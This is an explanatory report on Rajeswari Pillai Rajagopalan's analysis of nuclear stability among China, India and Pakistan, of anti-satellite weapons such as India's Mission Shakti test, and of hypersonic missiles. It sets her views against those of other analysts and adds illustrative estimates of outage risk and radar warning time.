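# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on emerging technologies and strategic stability in Asia

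## Rajagopalan's work and the nuclear rivalry of China, India and Pakistan

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security analyst who writes about nuclear weapons, the military use of space and rivalries among Asia's larger powers. She is a resident senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Her work bears on how new kinds of weapons change nuclear relations among China, India and Pakistan. India has fought wars with both neighbours and still disputes its borders with them.

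According to her ASPI biography, she worked from 2003 to 2007 as an assistant director in India's National Security Council Secretariat, which supports the government's top security body. She then joined the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, where she directed the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. From 2018 to 2024 she wrote a weekly column for the online magazine The Diplomat. Her books include *The Dragon's Fire* (2009), on Chinese military strategy, and *Clashing Titans* (2012), on insecurity among Asia's great powers. She also advised a United Nations expert group on space weapons. Her career puts her close to the officials whose thinking she describes, which helps her access and probably influences her assumptions.

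Rajagopalan writes more often about space than about hypersonic missiles or AI. The Observer Research Foundation's list of her commentaries from August 2019 to May 2024 has about thirty English titles on space, two on hypersonic missiles and one that mentions AI, for a column on chip exports. She has written about nuclear weapons less often than about space, but at greater length.

### Deterrence and stability

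Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Strategists disagree about how much second-strike capability a state needs. Rajesh Basrur explains in *The Challenge of Nuclear Modernization* that, for those who favour small forces, a state's arsenal need only survive the first blow and then do damage the attacker would find unacceptable.

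Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first during a confrontation (crisis stability) or to build more or better weapons in peacetime (arms-race stability). A weapon can strengthen deterrence and still weaken both kinds of stability.

A MIRV missile (for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle") carries several warheads that can each hit a separate target. If a country has ten missiles with one warhead each, and its rival needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile, the rival must use twenty warheads to destroy ten. With four warheads on each missile, any missile that survives can retaliate with four warheads instead of one, which improves deterrence. But the rival's twenty warheads would now destroy forty, so in a crisis it gains more by striking first. The owner, knowing this, has a reason to fire before losing the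 missiles. Moving them around by road or putting them in submarines weakens the effect, since the rival has to find them. Basrur, in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *China-India Brief #268* (2026), adds that a rival cannot tell how many warheads each missile carries, and he expects that uncertainty to feed a peacetime arms race in both missiles and defences.

### Three rivals and a fourth

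China, India and Pakistan lack the stopping point available to two rivals, who can stop building once each feels sure it can retaliate. India builds long-range missiles and missile submarines with China in mind, but Pakistan has to take them into account too. China sizes its own forces against those of the United States. Basrur describes a strategic chain that extends from the United States to Pakistan, and most of the pressure in it runs in that direction. In a 2016 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Xiaoping Yang started from the premise that China had long seen no need to respond to India as a nuclear power. If that still holds, Indian restraint does little to encourage Chinese restraint, and a bargain between India and Pakistan would not address India's problem with China.

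The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose estimates Rajagopalan uses, estimated that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The Indian coaching site Vision IAS (2026) gives SIPRI's figures for India and Pakistan in its summary of the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*.

| State | Warheads, January 2026 | Policy on first use |
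|---|---|---|
| China | about 620 | Pledges not to use nuclear weapons first |
| India | about 190 | Pledges not to use them first, and threatens massive retaliation |
| Pakistan | about 170 | Makes no such pledge |

Pakistan's position follows from its weakness in conventional forces. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* says that nuclear weapons could be an equaliser for Pakistan's leaders in a war they were about to lose. This also tempts them to threaten escalation in lesser crises.

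### Balakot and the nuclear bluff

Rajagopalan discussed that threat in *India-Pakistan Dynamics after Balakot* (2020), an article for the website South Asian Voices. In February 2019 the Pakistan-based group Jaish-e-Muhammad killed nearly 40 Indian troops, and India responded with an airstrike on a militant camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Earlier Indian governments had held back after the attacks on Parliament in 2001 and Mumbai in 2008, and she thinks this was probably because they feared a limited strike could escalate into a nuclear exchange. She dates the change to 2016, when India responded to an attack on an army camp by raiding across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. India publicised those raids, whereas previous governments had kept quiet about theirs.

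Pakistan responded to Balakot with conventional forces, hit no Indian facility, and returned a captured pilot without demanding anything. Rajagopalan concluded that India had "called the nuclear bluff twice now". She also thought Pakistan could no longer count on foreign powers to step in on its side, since the United States and others now valued India as a counterweight to China.

Two episodes are weak evidence for the first conclusion. They show that Pakistan's nuclear threshold is above a cross-border raid and a single airstrike, but not how far above. In *How Different Is the “New Normal” from the Old Normal*, Toby Dalton (2020) doubted that much had changed, arguing that the situation after Balakot looked more violent but might closely resemble what came before. The May 2025 conflict also ended without nuclear use. But even if Rajagopalan is right, each strike that goes unpunished makes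 a larger one easier to order.

Rajagopalan could not tell whether Balakot was a shift in strategy or a one-off for a domestic audience, and she warned that a shrinking defence budget could leave India worse off in the first stage of any escalation. Walter Ladwig of King's College London, a fellow guest on a Brookings podcast in October 2023, said that in 2019 Pakistani air-to-air missiles outranged India's and Pakistan's air force jammed Indian communications. By January 2025 Rajagopalan was again describing nuclear escalation as a serious problem with Pakistan, in contrast to China.

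### China's build-up

In July 2023, Rajagopalan recorded a video for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), *What China's Nuclear Advances Mean for India*. According to USIP's summary, she said that China's new weapons alone had not alarmed New Delhi, but that Indian leaders should watch for any shift in China's no-first-use policy or any move towards first-strike options.

She gave her reasons on the Brookings podcast that October. Both countries had kept small arsenals and had pledged no first use. Indian officials also assumed that Chinese leaders were too responsible to talk casually about nuclear weapons, as she thinks Pakistani leaders do. Even the Galwan Valley clash of 2020, which killed twenty Indian soldiers, had no nuclear side. Toby Dalton and Tong Zhao (2020) found the same calm less reassuring in *At a Crossroads?*, because both governments may believe they have things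 under control, and their dismissiveness could feed a dangerous competition.

*India's Changing Attitude toward Nuclear Expansion* (2024), a chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, is her most detailed account of what could upset the calm. She writes that India had been comfortable with a Chinese arsenal of three to four hundred warheads. If China passes 1,000, India might feel compelled to reconsider the size of its own force. If China then matched the United States, with several thousand warheads, it could gain a first-strike advantage over India. That would call India's own no-first-use pledge into question, because a state that makes such a pledge has to be confident that enough of its force would survive a first strike to retaliate.

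China's DF-26, a road-mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Indian officers who detected one in flight could not tell which kind it carried. Such uncertainty is a well-known cause of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side takes an act as more serious than the other intended. Rajagopalan also worries about launch-on-warning, the practice of firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. China could adopt it without formally dropping its no-first-use pledge, but the pledge would then reassure India less.

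She considers Chinese help to Pakistan the most serious indirect threat. China has already supplied missiles and warhead designs, and she fears it could also supply submarine or MIRV technology.

On the podcast she also asked whether a much larger Chinese arsenal would make India more timid in a conventional border war. That possibility is in tension with her reading of Balakot, in which Pakistan's nuclear threats failed to restrain India. Although she does not say so explicitly, the two can both be true if nuclear threats restrain an opponent mainly when the state making them also has stronger conventional forces, as China does against India and Pakistan does not.

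### India's answer

India has focused on range and survivability. Rajagopalan told Brookings that its arsenal had grown by only 4.5 to 5 warheads a year since 1998, and that the real gaps were in delivery. The only missile then operational on its submarines had a range of 750 kilometres, too short to matter against China. In the 2024 chapter, she estimates that India needs at least four missile submarines to keep one on patrol at all times, and that its sea-based force will remain a work in progress for another decade or so.

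Her figures for the range of the Agni-5, India's longest-range missile, vary. In the chapter she gives 5,000 kilometres and says the missile cannot cover all of China, which would require a range of 7,000 or more. In a column two months earlier, *Maiden Test for India's Agni-5 MIRV Missile* (2024), she wrote that the official figure of 5,000 was probably an understatement, and by January 2025 she was giving 7,000 to 8,000, enough to reach every Chinese target. If that last figure is right, India will close the gap on land that she stressed in 2023 and 2024 as soon as it deploys the missile in numbers.

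The column followed India's first test of the Agni-5 with multiple warheads, on 11 March 2024. She warned that as China expands its arsenal, India may feel it has to keep pace and Pakistan may react, which could lead to an expensive, spiralling arms race in South Asia. She wrote that "a lot hinges" on China's conduct, and Xi Jinping's record gave her little confidence in it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Indian Test-Launch of MIRV Missile Latest Sign Of Emerging Nuclear Arms Race*, judged that India would need several more flights before the system was operational. India tested the system again in May 2026, and Subhankar Paul (2026), in *India enters elite MIRV club*, reported that it sent payloads to targets across a large area of the Indian Ocean.

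The fullest statement of her views is *Assessing India's Perceptions of China's Nuclear Expansion*, which USIP published in January 2025. It is based on 21 interviews, mostly with retired officers and officials, conducted from April to August 2023, before the May 2025 conflict. Almost all the interviewees took their information on Chinese forces from Western open sources, so their agreement about the threat partly reflects American estimates. She concludes that India will not seek parity with China, that its response will stay "cautious and limited", and that nuclear weapons are unlikely to play a part even in a full-scale border war. Support for no first use was widespread among the former officials but weak. She thought a new nuclear test was the Chinese step most likely to change India's course, and that India would almost certainly match it.

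### Is China the driver?

The usual Pakistani view is that India's programmes cause the instability. Nasir Hafeez (2024), in *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*, goes back to May 1974, when India exploded a device that it described as peaceful; the scientist who led the team admitted in 1997 that it was a weapons test. In 1998 India tested first and Pakistan followed within weeks. Timing is also a problem for the chain that Rajagopalan drew in her Agni-5 column, because Pakistan first tested its own multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, in January 2017, seven years before India's multiple-warhead test. Pakistan's military justified the Ababeel by citing the spread of missile defences in the region, which India was building.

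Rajagopalan grants some of this in her 2024 chapter, where she writes that the motives for the 1974 test remain unclear, that Pakistan's programme prompted India to restart its own in the 1980s, and that China was probably not the main driver before 1998. Her evidence supports the narrower claim that China has since shaped the kinds of weapon India builds. India does not need a missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres to reach Pakistan, for example. But the crises of 2016 and 2019 began with militant attacks and escalated when India decided to strike, and no Chinese action was part of either sequence.

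Other analysts question whether India has to respond to China at all. Rajesh Rajagopalan, a different scholar with a similar name, argues in The Print that China's buildup is aimed at status and parity with the United States, and that India has no need to compete. Basrur calls India "relatively cautious" next to China but still sees a clear departure from its earlier minimalism, which he blames on borrowed Cold War ideas about what deterrence requires. He points out that North Korea deters the United States with much cruder forces. This is a harder objection to Rajeswari Rajagopalan's account than the Pakistani one, because she writes that India could feel "compelled" to respond to outside pressure, while Basrur regards the response as a choice made in New Delhi.

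Recent estimates don't fully support either side. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. It would need to add about 95 a year from here to reach 1,000 by January 2030, so Rajagopalan's threshold is some way off. India has nonetheless gone from roughly 160 warheads at the time of her interviews to about 190. That is around ten a year, double the rate she gave in 2023, though these are outside estimates, and a change in how warheads are estimated can look like growth.

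Greater readiness may be the change that most affects crisis stability. China and India used to store their warheads apart from their missiles, so neither could launch quickly. In her 2024 chapter, Rajagopalan noted that both were adopting missiles sealed in canisters, which suggested that the warheads were already fitted. Kristensen and Korda now estimate that China may have up to 34 warheads with its operational forces. SIPRI's table lists 12 for India, according to The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*.

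## Anti-satellite weapons and deterrence between India and China

Indian commanders monitor the Chinese border partly by satellite. *India's National Security Space Policy* (Rajagopalan 2024) lists the satellites that help them. The RISAT series uses radar, which works at night and through cloud. GSAT-7, in orbit since 2013, carries the navy's communications far from the mainland, and EMISAT detects enemy radar signals. India also has its own regional navigation satellites, so its forces can find their position and guide their weapons without relying on a foreign system. During the Cold War, the superpowers also used satellites to warn of nuclear attack.

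A country planning a large attack would want to blind the defender first. Tellis (2019), in *India's ASAT Test*, quotes an Indian commentator who hoped India could do this to China by knocking out its reconnaissance satellites "before the guns open up on the ground". Indian officers have to assume that Chinese planners can think the same way, so losing a satellite in a crisis can look like preparation for a large attack.

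The same satellites may serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Rajagopalan points out that Cold War governments used space mainly for strategic purposes, such as gathering intelligence and verifying compliance with arms treaties, whereas armies now depend on it in conventional warfare. An attacker trying only to hamper troops at a border might therefore disable a satellite the defender also needs to control its nuclear weapons.

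### How to attack a satellite

Counterspace capability means any way of destroying, damaging, jamming, blinding or hacking satellites and their ground links. An anti-satellite (ASAT) weapon is most often a missile fired from the ground. It only has to climb into the satellite's path and collide with it, so it doesn't need to reach orbit or carry explosives. A co-orbital weapon is a satellite that manoeuvres close to its target and then rams, grabs or interferes with it.

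The other methods work without physical contact. A laser can dazzle a satellite's camera or, with enough power, burn it out. A jammer drowns out a signal with noise on the same frequency, while a spoofer sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A hacker can get in through a ground station, a user's terminal or an antenna, and might then take command of the satellite.

The risk of escalation depends partly on whether the victim can recover and identify the attacker, and whether the attack leaves debris that threatens everyone's satellites. The table combines Tellis's assessments with those in Rajagopalan's *Electronic and Cyber Warfare in Outer Space* (2019), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

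| Method | Is the damage reversible? | Can the victim identify the attacker? | Does it leave debris? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | No | Usually, since a launch is hard to hide | Yes |
| Co-orbital satellite | Not after a collision, possibly after a push off course | Often, but its purpose may be unclear | Yes if it collides |
| Laser or microwave weapon | Yes after dazzling, no after burning out sensors or circuits | With difficulty | No |
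| Jamming or spoofing | Yes, once the transmitter stops | With difficulty, though specialists can locate some jammers | No |
| Cyberattack | Usually, unless the hacker uses up the fuel or wrecks the electronics | With great difficulty | No |

### The tests of 2007 and 2019

In January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its own old weather satellites, about 865 kilometres up. The collision produced some 3,000 pieces of debris. They will stay in orbit for decades, because the air at that height is too thin to slow them down quickly.

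India followed with its own anti-satellite test, Mission Shakti, on 27 March 2019. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's weapons laboratory, used an interceptor from its missile defence programme to hit a small satellite at an altitude of 282 kilometres. India had launched the target two months earlier, and a first attempt to hit it in February had failed. Tellis puts the closing speed at 9.8 kilometres a second and the debris at about 400 fragments, most of which he expected to fall within weeks or months. A few pieces rose as high as 1,000 kilometres, so hitting a satellite in low orbit reduces the danger to other satellites but does not remove it.

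India could have avoided making debris by flying an interceptor past a chosen point in space. Tellis thinks it wanted a real collision because nothing less would have convinced China. India became the fourth country to test an anti-satellite weapon, after the United States, Russia and China. Davenport (2019), in *Indian ASAT Test Raises Space Risks*, reported concern that other countries would follow.

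### Rajagopalan's case for an Indian capability

Rajagopalan traces India's anti-satellite test, Mission Shakti, to China's 2007 test. In a discussion that The Hindu published soon after Mission Shakti, she said that India had worried since 2007 about what would happen if China shot down or temporarily disabled an Indian satellite. Before then, India's investments in space had been largely civilian, she wrote in the Observer Research Foundation's *India's Strategy In Space Is Changing. Here's Why* (2019). India's concern is hard to dispute, since it keeps many of its satellites in low orbits and China had shown that it could hit a satellite there.

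Her next premise is that a country without a comparable weapon is vulnerable. In *India's Space Priorities Are Shifting Toward National Security*, Rajagopalan (2022) writes that India's political, military and scientific officials all agreed the country needed a way to deter attacks on its satellites. Manmohan Singh's government approved research but never ordered a test. She writes that by the time Narendra Modi ordered one, India had concluded that international rules would either not emerge or not protect it.

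She concludes from this that the test served deterrence. India can only use such a missile to threaten China's satellites in return, because the missile cannot shield Indian satellites from a Chinese attack. The argument therefore depends on how much losing satellites would hurt China.

Vipin Narang, an American scholar of nuclear strategy, thinks anti-satellite attacks would not do enough damage to give India a real advantage over either China or Pakistan. Bommakanti (2019), in *'Soft Kill' or 'Hard Kill'?*, quotes him as saying that India could knock out Pakistan's very few satellites but "cannot do the same to China". China has too many satellites for India to destroy, while Pakistan has so few that losing them would not matter much.

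According to The Space Review's *India's space security policy, part 2*, India had just over 60 satellites at the time, civilian ones included, and made fewer than ten launches a year, while China made more than 60 launches in 2022 alone. If each country shot down ten of the other's satellites, India would lose about a sixth of its fleet. China would lose a much smaller share, and it was launching rockets at more than six times India's rate.

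Kartik Bommakanti, who wrote his paper for the Observer Research Foundation while Rajagopalan worked there, replies that India needs parity rather than an advantage. He wants it to test ASAT missiles from ships and aircraft as well as from land, which would make the threat more flexible and harder to eliminate. The essay in The Space Review persuasively counters that nuclear powers spread their missiles across land, sea and air because an enemy may try to destroy those missiles first. In a space war, the enemy would target satellites, which extra launchers would not protect.

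Rajagopalan's claims for the test are more modest than Bommakanti's. She told The Hindu that India's "deterrence capability is not a war-fighting capability", by which she seems to have meant that India had shown what it could do without planning to fight in space. In the same discussion, however, she said it was encouraging that the countries that had tested ASAT weapons had not made deterrence part of their space policies, and that this should continue. These positions are difficult to reconcile, because if the Indian test deters China, India has started to practise deterrence in space, whatever its official policy.

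She also gave The Hindu a reason for the test that doesn't depend on deterrence. India did not want a space treaty to ban ASAT tests before it had carried one out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had left India out in a similar way, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967, and India's first explosion came in 1974. This argument is stronger than her deterrence argument, because a single successful test put India among the countries that had already tested, however many satellites China has.

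By October 2023 she was more doubtful about deterrence. In the Brookings Institution's *India-China security competition on land, at sea, in space, and beyond* (2023), she described the test as an effort to catch up, with "a message for China", and said it would not by itself give India the deterrence it wanted. DRDO said it was also working on lasers and co-orbital weapons, but she advised taking its claims with a "spoon of salt". In the 2024 chapter she called ASAT weapons "inherently destabilizing" and acknowledged questions about whether India's would deter China, but said it appeared to have sent a political message for now.

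In her view, none of this makes the test a mistake, though the deterrent's value is uncertain. A country may find it hard to do without a weapon once a rival has it, even if the weapon is bad for everyone. But she had already written in 2022 that the test undermined India's own interest in a peaceful outer space, and that an unrestrained race to deploy ASAT weapons could threaten Indian satellites.

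### Tellis's objection

Ashley Tellis, an India specialist then at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the test was "perhaps necessary" but would not protect India's satellites in a major conflict with China. He thought that after the international criticism in 2007, China would avoid attacks that leave debris except as a last resort. It had moved towards jammers, lasers, cyberattacks and satellites with robotic arms. An Indian missile could deter China from smashing Indian satellites, but he considered that the least likely form of attack.

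Tellis reasons that India's threat is out of proportion to some of the attacks it would need to deter. If China jams an Indian satellite for an hour, India's tested response is to destroy a Chinese one and scatter debris through an orbit that India also uses. Chinese leaders would probably not believe that India would do this, so the threat would not deter them. The Indian foreign ministry's own claim for the test was fairly narrow. It spoke of deterring threats to satellites "from long range missiles", which are only part of what Tellis thought India had to fear.

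He also doubted that Indian restraint or threats could do much to slow the Chinese programme, since China was building these weapons mainly to use against the United States. He advised putting more effort into keeping satellites working under attack and replacing lost ones quickly. He still saw a need for some offensive weapons that do not create debris.

Rajagopalan does not appear to have answered Tellis or Narang by name. She later conceded Tellis's main point, that the missile is not enough, and had begun writing about the other kinds of attack within weeks of the test. Rajagopalan and Tellis differ over how directly China threatens India in space today. In the Brookings Institution interview, she said that China had been testing its counterspace methods against the United States, and perhaps not so much against India. Tellis reported that Indian security managers had complained privately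 that China had already probed Indian space systems in peacetime. Outsiders cannot check these complaints, but India might not publicise any such intrusions.

### Attacks without debris

In her May 2019 UNIDIR paper, Rajagopalan argues that states are turning from costly ASAT missiles to electronic and cyber methods that are cheaper and easier to deny. The governments of China and Russia funded the project, but she lists both among the countries with these capabilities. According to reports she cites, China tried to blind American spy satellites with lasers in 2006. Hackers reached two American satellites in 2007 and 2008 through a ground station in Norway. On the second occasion they completed every step needed to command the satellite but did no harm. An American commission linked the intrusions to China, but the US government did not directly accuse anyone. Rajagopalan warns that her list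 of electronic attacks is unverified, a fair caveat because states value these methods largely for their secrecy.

She returned to the subject in *The Monthly Roundup*, a 2025 newsletter for ASPI, where she suggested that China used the early intrusions both to test its techniques and to send the United States a political message. A message only works if the recipient can guess who sent it, so instead of full deniability, an attacker may want just enough doubt to avoid punishment.

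Rajagopalan wrote in *Enhancing Cybersecurity in Outer Space* (The Diplomat, 2024) that jamming and spoofing appeal to criminals as well as states because these methods are easy, cheap and deniable. Such attacks could deprive armed forces of satellite surveillance data, navigation and precise time signals. The more possible culprits there are, the harder it is for a government to decide whom to blame, and so to deter attacks by threatening retaliation.

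Lasers and microwave weapons are further off for India. In The Diplomat's *What Are India's Plans for Directed Energy Weapons?* (2020), Rajagopalan judged that India was probably developing them in response to China. In 2017 DRDO reportedly tested a one-kilowatt laser that took 36 seconds to make a hole in a metal sheet 250 metres away. DRDO planned weapons of up to 100 kilowatts. The UNIDIR paper cites a claim by Chinese scientists that they had blinded a satellite in 2005 with a laser of 50 to 100 kilowatts. But most of the Indian projects Rajagopalan describes were intended for use against drones and other targets near the ground, so her column is better evidence of India's general ambitions than of any plan to attack satellites.

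In her 2025 newsletter, Rajagopalan goes further than in her earlier recommendations, urging like-minded states to develop their own advanced cyber, electronic warfare and counterspace capabilities to counter China. This would give India the proportionate responses that Tellis said it lacked. It would also put more of these weapons into use, and she warns in the same piece that victims struggle to tell an attack from a malfunction. Chinese officers would find India's responses at least as hard to interpret as Indian officers find China's attacks.

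### When a satellite goes silent

Rajagopalan's most important point about crisis stability, from the UNIDIR paper, is that losing a satellite service at a tense moment could cause inadvertent escalation even if the loss had a natural or mechanical cause.

Suppose Indian and Chinese troops are facing each other in Ladakh, and an Indian radar satellite stops responding to its ground station. The satellite may have broken down, China may be jamming it to hide troop movements, or China may be about to attack. Jamming should show up as noise on the satellite's frequency, and a fault may have left odd readings in the last data it sent. But a satellite in low orbit is within reach of a given ground station for only minutes at a time, so finding the cause could take hours.

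Some invented numbers illustrate how much a single outage can raise the estimated chance of attack. Suppose that over 10,000 days of standoff, China attacks on 100 days and silences the satellite on half of those, or 50 days. On the other 9,900 days, faults and minor jamming silence it 2 per cent of the time, or 198 days. The satellite is therefore silent on 248 days, 50 of which are days of attack, so an outage raises the estimated chance of attack from one in a hundred to about one in five. Indian leaders would be right to feel much more alarmed, but there would still be about a four in five chance that no attack was coming.

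If a second satellite also goes silent, an attack becomes by far the more likely explanation. If China silences each satellite independently on half of the 100 days when it attacks, both would be down on 25 of those days. Separate faults would silence both on only about four of the days without an attack. This comparison holds only if faults in the two satellites are unrelated, and a power cut at a ground station that serves both could also silence them together.

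If routine Chinese jamming caused outages on 20 per cent of peaceful days instead of 2 per cent, only about one outage in forty would mean an attack. Indian officers would panic less but be easier to surprise.

If India mistakes an attack on a satellite for a fault, it loses time while Chinese forces advance. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may retaliate against a country that has done nothing, and whose leaders will see the Indian move as the first strike. Nishant Rajeev of RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore, wrote in March 2025 that a missile strike would be highly escalatory and that India lacked good alternatives in space. He thought India might respond at sea instead, where it feels stronger, which would widen a local border conflict. The scenario is plausible, since he also reports that China placed four anti-satellite jammers near the border in Arunachal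 Pradesh in October 2020, during the Ladakh standoff.

A spare satellite would help India more than a better missile here, because it could wait for the engineers if it had another source for the same pictures.

### Capabilities in 2025 and 2026

China is well ahead in spare satellites too. According to RSIS, it plans internet constellations totaling nearly 38,000 satellites, far more than India could shoot down. India plans 52 new surveillance satellites over ten years, which would be a large increase for India and is closer to the advice of Tellis and The Space Review than to Bommakanti's. Rajeev thinks the present gap gives China an incentive to extend a border conflict into space, because India would suffer far more than China.

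China has also become better at operating its satellites close to others. In her 2025 newsletter, Rajagopalan noted that one Chinese satellite had refuelled another in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, which she called the first mission of its kind. She considers refuelling mostly defensive, but a satellite that can dock with a friendly craft may be able to interfere with a hostile one.

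Recent wars support Tellis's forecast about how countries would attack satellites. The Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that tracks these weapons, found in its 2026 report that countries were using only non-destructive methods in active conflicts, according to Business Standard's *The next war could begin in orbit* (2026). As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it hacked the ground equipment of the Viasat satellite network and cut off internet terminals across Ukraine and parts of Europe. Ukraine then relied more on Starlink, whose thousands of small satellites were much harder to disrupt. China or India could still use missiles against satellites in a war between them, but a country preparing for the more likely, non-destructive attacks would spend its money on resilience.

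Rajagopalan writes little about Pakistan in her work on space, but India's military leadership now takes the country more seriously. On 27 November 2026 General Raja Subramani, India's chief of defence staff, said that Pakistan's space capability was improving with Chinese help and that India should assume Turkish help as well. *Pakistan's space capabilities, boosted by China and Turkey, add to India's security concerns* (The New Indian Express, 2026) also quotes him as saying that whatever China has in surveillance, navigation and timing "will be available to the Pakistanis". He was arguing for stronger Indian capabilities, and Rajagopalan's advice to read such statements with budgets in mind applies to generals as much as to DRDO.

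The scientist D. Raghunandan, who took part in the 2019 discussion in The Hindu with Rajagopalan, pointed out that many countries use satellites belonging to others, so shooting down a country's own satellites may not cut off its armed forces. If he is right, Narang's objection becomes stronger. India could destroy every satellite Pakistan owns and still leave Pakistani commanders with Chinese images and navigation signals. To take those away, India would have to interfere with Chinese satellites and risk bringing China into the war.

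## Hypersonic missiles, AI and the time left to decide

Decision time is the time leaders have between a warning of attack and the last moment at which they can respond. In a missile attack, they have only minutes. Radar crews or satellites first have to detect the missile. Officers then identify what it is and where it is heading, and report it to someone with the authority to respond. That person has to decide early enough for the forces to receive the order and carry it out. The missile's flight time limits the whole sequence, so a delay at any other step leaves less time for the decision.

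How long a leader can wait before responding depends on what would be lost by waiting. An air defence crew has to fire before the missile lands, whereas a government with second-strike capability can retaliate afterwards. China and India have both pledged no first use, so in principle both can wait. A short warning becomes a nuclear danger mainly when a government doubts that its weapons or leaders would survive a first strike.

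| Technology | Steps affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glider | Detection, identification | Ground radar picks it up later, and its target is harder to predict |
| Missile that can carry either kind of warhead | Identification | Radar cannot show whether the warhead is nuclear |
| Attacks on satellites or computer networks | Detection, report, order | Warnings and orders may arrive late or not at all |
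| AI that advises commanders | Identification, report | Faster analysis, with errors that may be hard to spot |
| Autonomous weapon | Decision | No person approves the individual attack |

Rajagopalan has written most clearly about the difficulty of identifying which kind of warhead a missile carries. In her chapter of *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies* (2024), which she edited with Sameer Patil, she extends her concern about the DF-26 to the older DF-21, a road-mobile missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. She says China's interest in "hot swapping", or switching a missile between conventional and nuclear warheads, is destabilising.

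### The hypersonic columns

A hypersonic glide vehicle carries a warhead and, after a rocket launches it, glides and manoeuvres in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Rajagopalan wrote two columns on hypersonic weapons for The Diplomat in the summer of 2021. *Hypersonic Missiles*, published that June, focuses on China's DF-17, which carries a glider 1,800 to 2,500 kilometres and which China first paraded in October 2019. She explained that a glider could weaken missile defences because its low altitude makes it difficult to track and its manoeuvring makes its path unpredictable.

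China says it is building such weapons because it fears the United States. In the Chinese account she quotes, American hypersonic missiles could destroy much of China's nuclear force in a surprise attack, and American missile defences could then stop the few missiles that survived. Russia makes a similar case. Its programme sped up after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and Vladimir Putin has said that weapons that can evade those defences preserve strategic stability.

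Rajagopalan did not judge whether China's reasoning was sincere. That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for missiles that can reach the United States, because a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire early. It is a poor explanation for the DF-17, whose range of 2,500 kilometres is too short to reach the American mainland. The DF-17 is better suited to attacking bases and ships in Asia, and she noted that Chinese officers had spoken of an anti-ship version.

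Her second column, *Russia Tests Hypersonic Zircon Missile* (The Diplomat, 2021), followed a July test in which a Russian frigate in the White Sea fired a Zircon cruise missile at a target more than 350 kilometres away. Russia said the missile flew at seven times the speed of sound. At that speed, the flight would take about three minutes. Rajagopalan cited reports that even the Aegis system on American warships reacts too slowly to intercept such a missile. She also quoted NATO's view that Russia's new missiles increased the risk of "escalation and miscalculation".

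Both columns are mainly about an arms race among the United States, Russia and China. The United States was already responding in 2021, with about 70 projects expected to cost almost $15 billion over ten years. Each column has one sentence on India, which Rajagopalan pairs with Australia. In June she wrote that both countries were pursuing hypersonic technology, and in July that they "have had to respond as well". She does not discuss in either column how a hypersonic glider would affect a crisis between India and China.

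The claim that India was responding is plausible but unproven. India tested a hypersonic demonstrator on 12 June 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hypersonic Weapons Affect South Asia Too* (2019), and was developing the BrahMos-2 missile with Russian help. The test came almost four months before China paraded the DF-17, but Indian officials could have known of a prototype that the United States had acknowledged in 2014.

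Prestige may also have mattered. CSIS's *What Does India's Hypersonic Missile Test Mean?* describes the long-range hypersonic missile test that India announced on 16 November 2024, days after China displayed a new glider at an air show. The defence minister celebrated India's entry into a "group of select nations". DRDO said the missile would carry "various payloads" more than 1,500 kilometres. If those payloads ever include nuclear warheads, Chinese and Pakistani officers will face the identification problem that Rajagopalan describes for India.

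### How a glider shortens the warning

Rajagopalan does not quantify the lost warning time, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a missile is fired from 2,000 kilometres away at a target with a powerful radar beside it, and only the curve of the Earth blocks the radar's view. The radar can detect an object at height *h* from a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres.

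A ballistic missile on its most efficient path climbs to about 460 kilometres. It passes 230 kilometres within two minutes of launch, and the radar can then detect it from about 1,700 kilometres away. A glider at an altitude of 40 kilometres stays below the radar's horizon until it is about 700 kilometres away. The glider is assumed to average 2.5 kilometres a second, since air resistance slows it down, and identifying the missile, reporting it and passing on an order are assumed to take four minutes in all.

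| | Ballistic missile | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | about 12 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| Distance at which radar can detect it | about 1,700 km | about 700 km |
| Warning before impact | about 10 minutes | just under 5 minutes |
| Time left for the decision | about 6 minutes | about 45 seconds |

The glider arrives a minute later than the ballistic missile but gives the defender only half as much warning. Its low path shortens the warning by about five minutes, while matching the ballistic missile's average speed would shorten it by only about another half-minute. The time left to decide shrinks proportionally much more than the warning does, because the other steps take four minutes in either case.

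Ankit Panda points out in *China's hi-tech missile ambitions are marching ahead at warp speed* that long-range ballistic missiles have reached hypersonic speeds since the first American ones, so speed is a poor guide to what is new about these weapons. The glider's advantage also depends on the defender's sensors. Gliders and ballistic missiles both need a launch rocket, and infrared satellites can detect its heat, so a country with such satellites would get nearly the same warning of each. It would still have trouble predicting where the glider was going. When Rajagopalan wrote her June column, the United States was seeking $256 million for a space sensor to track gliders.

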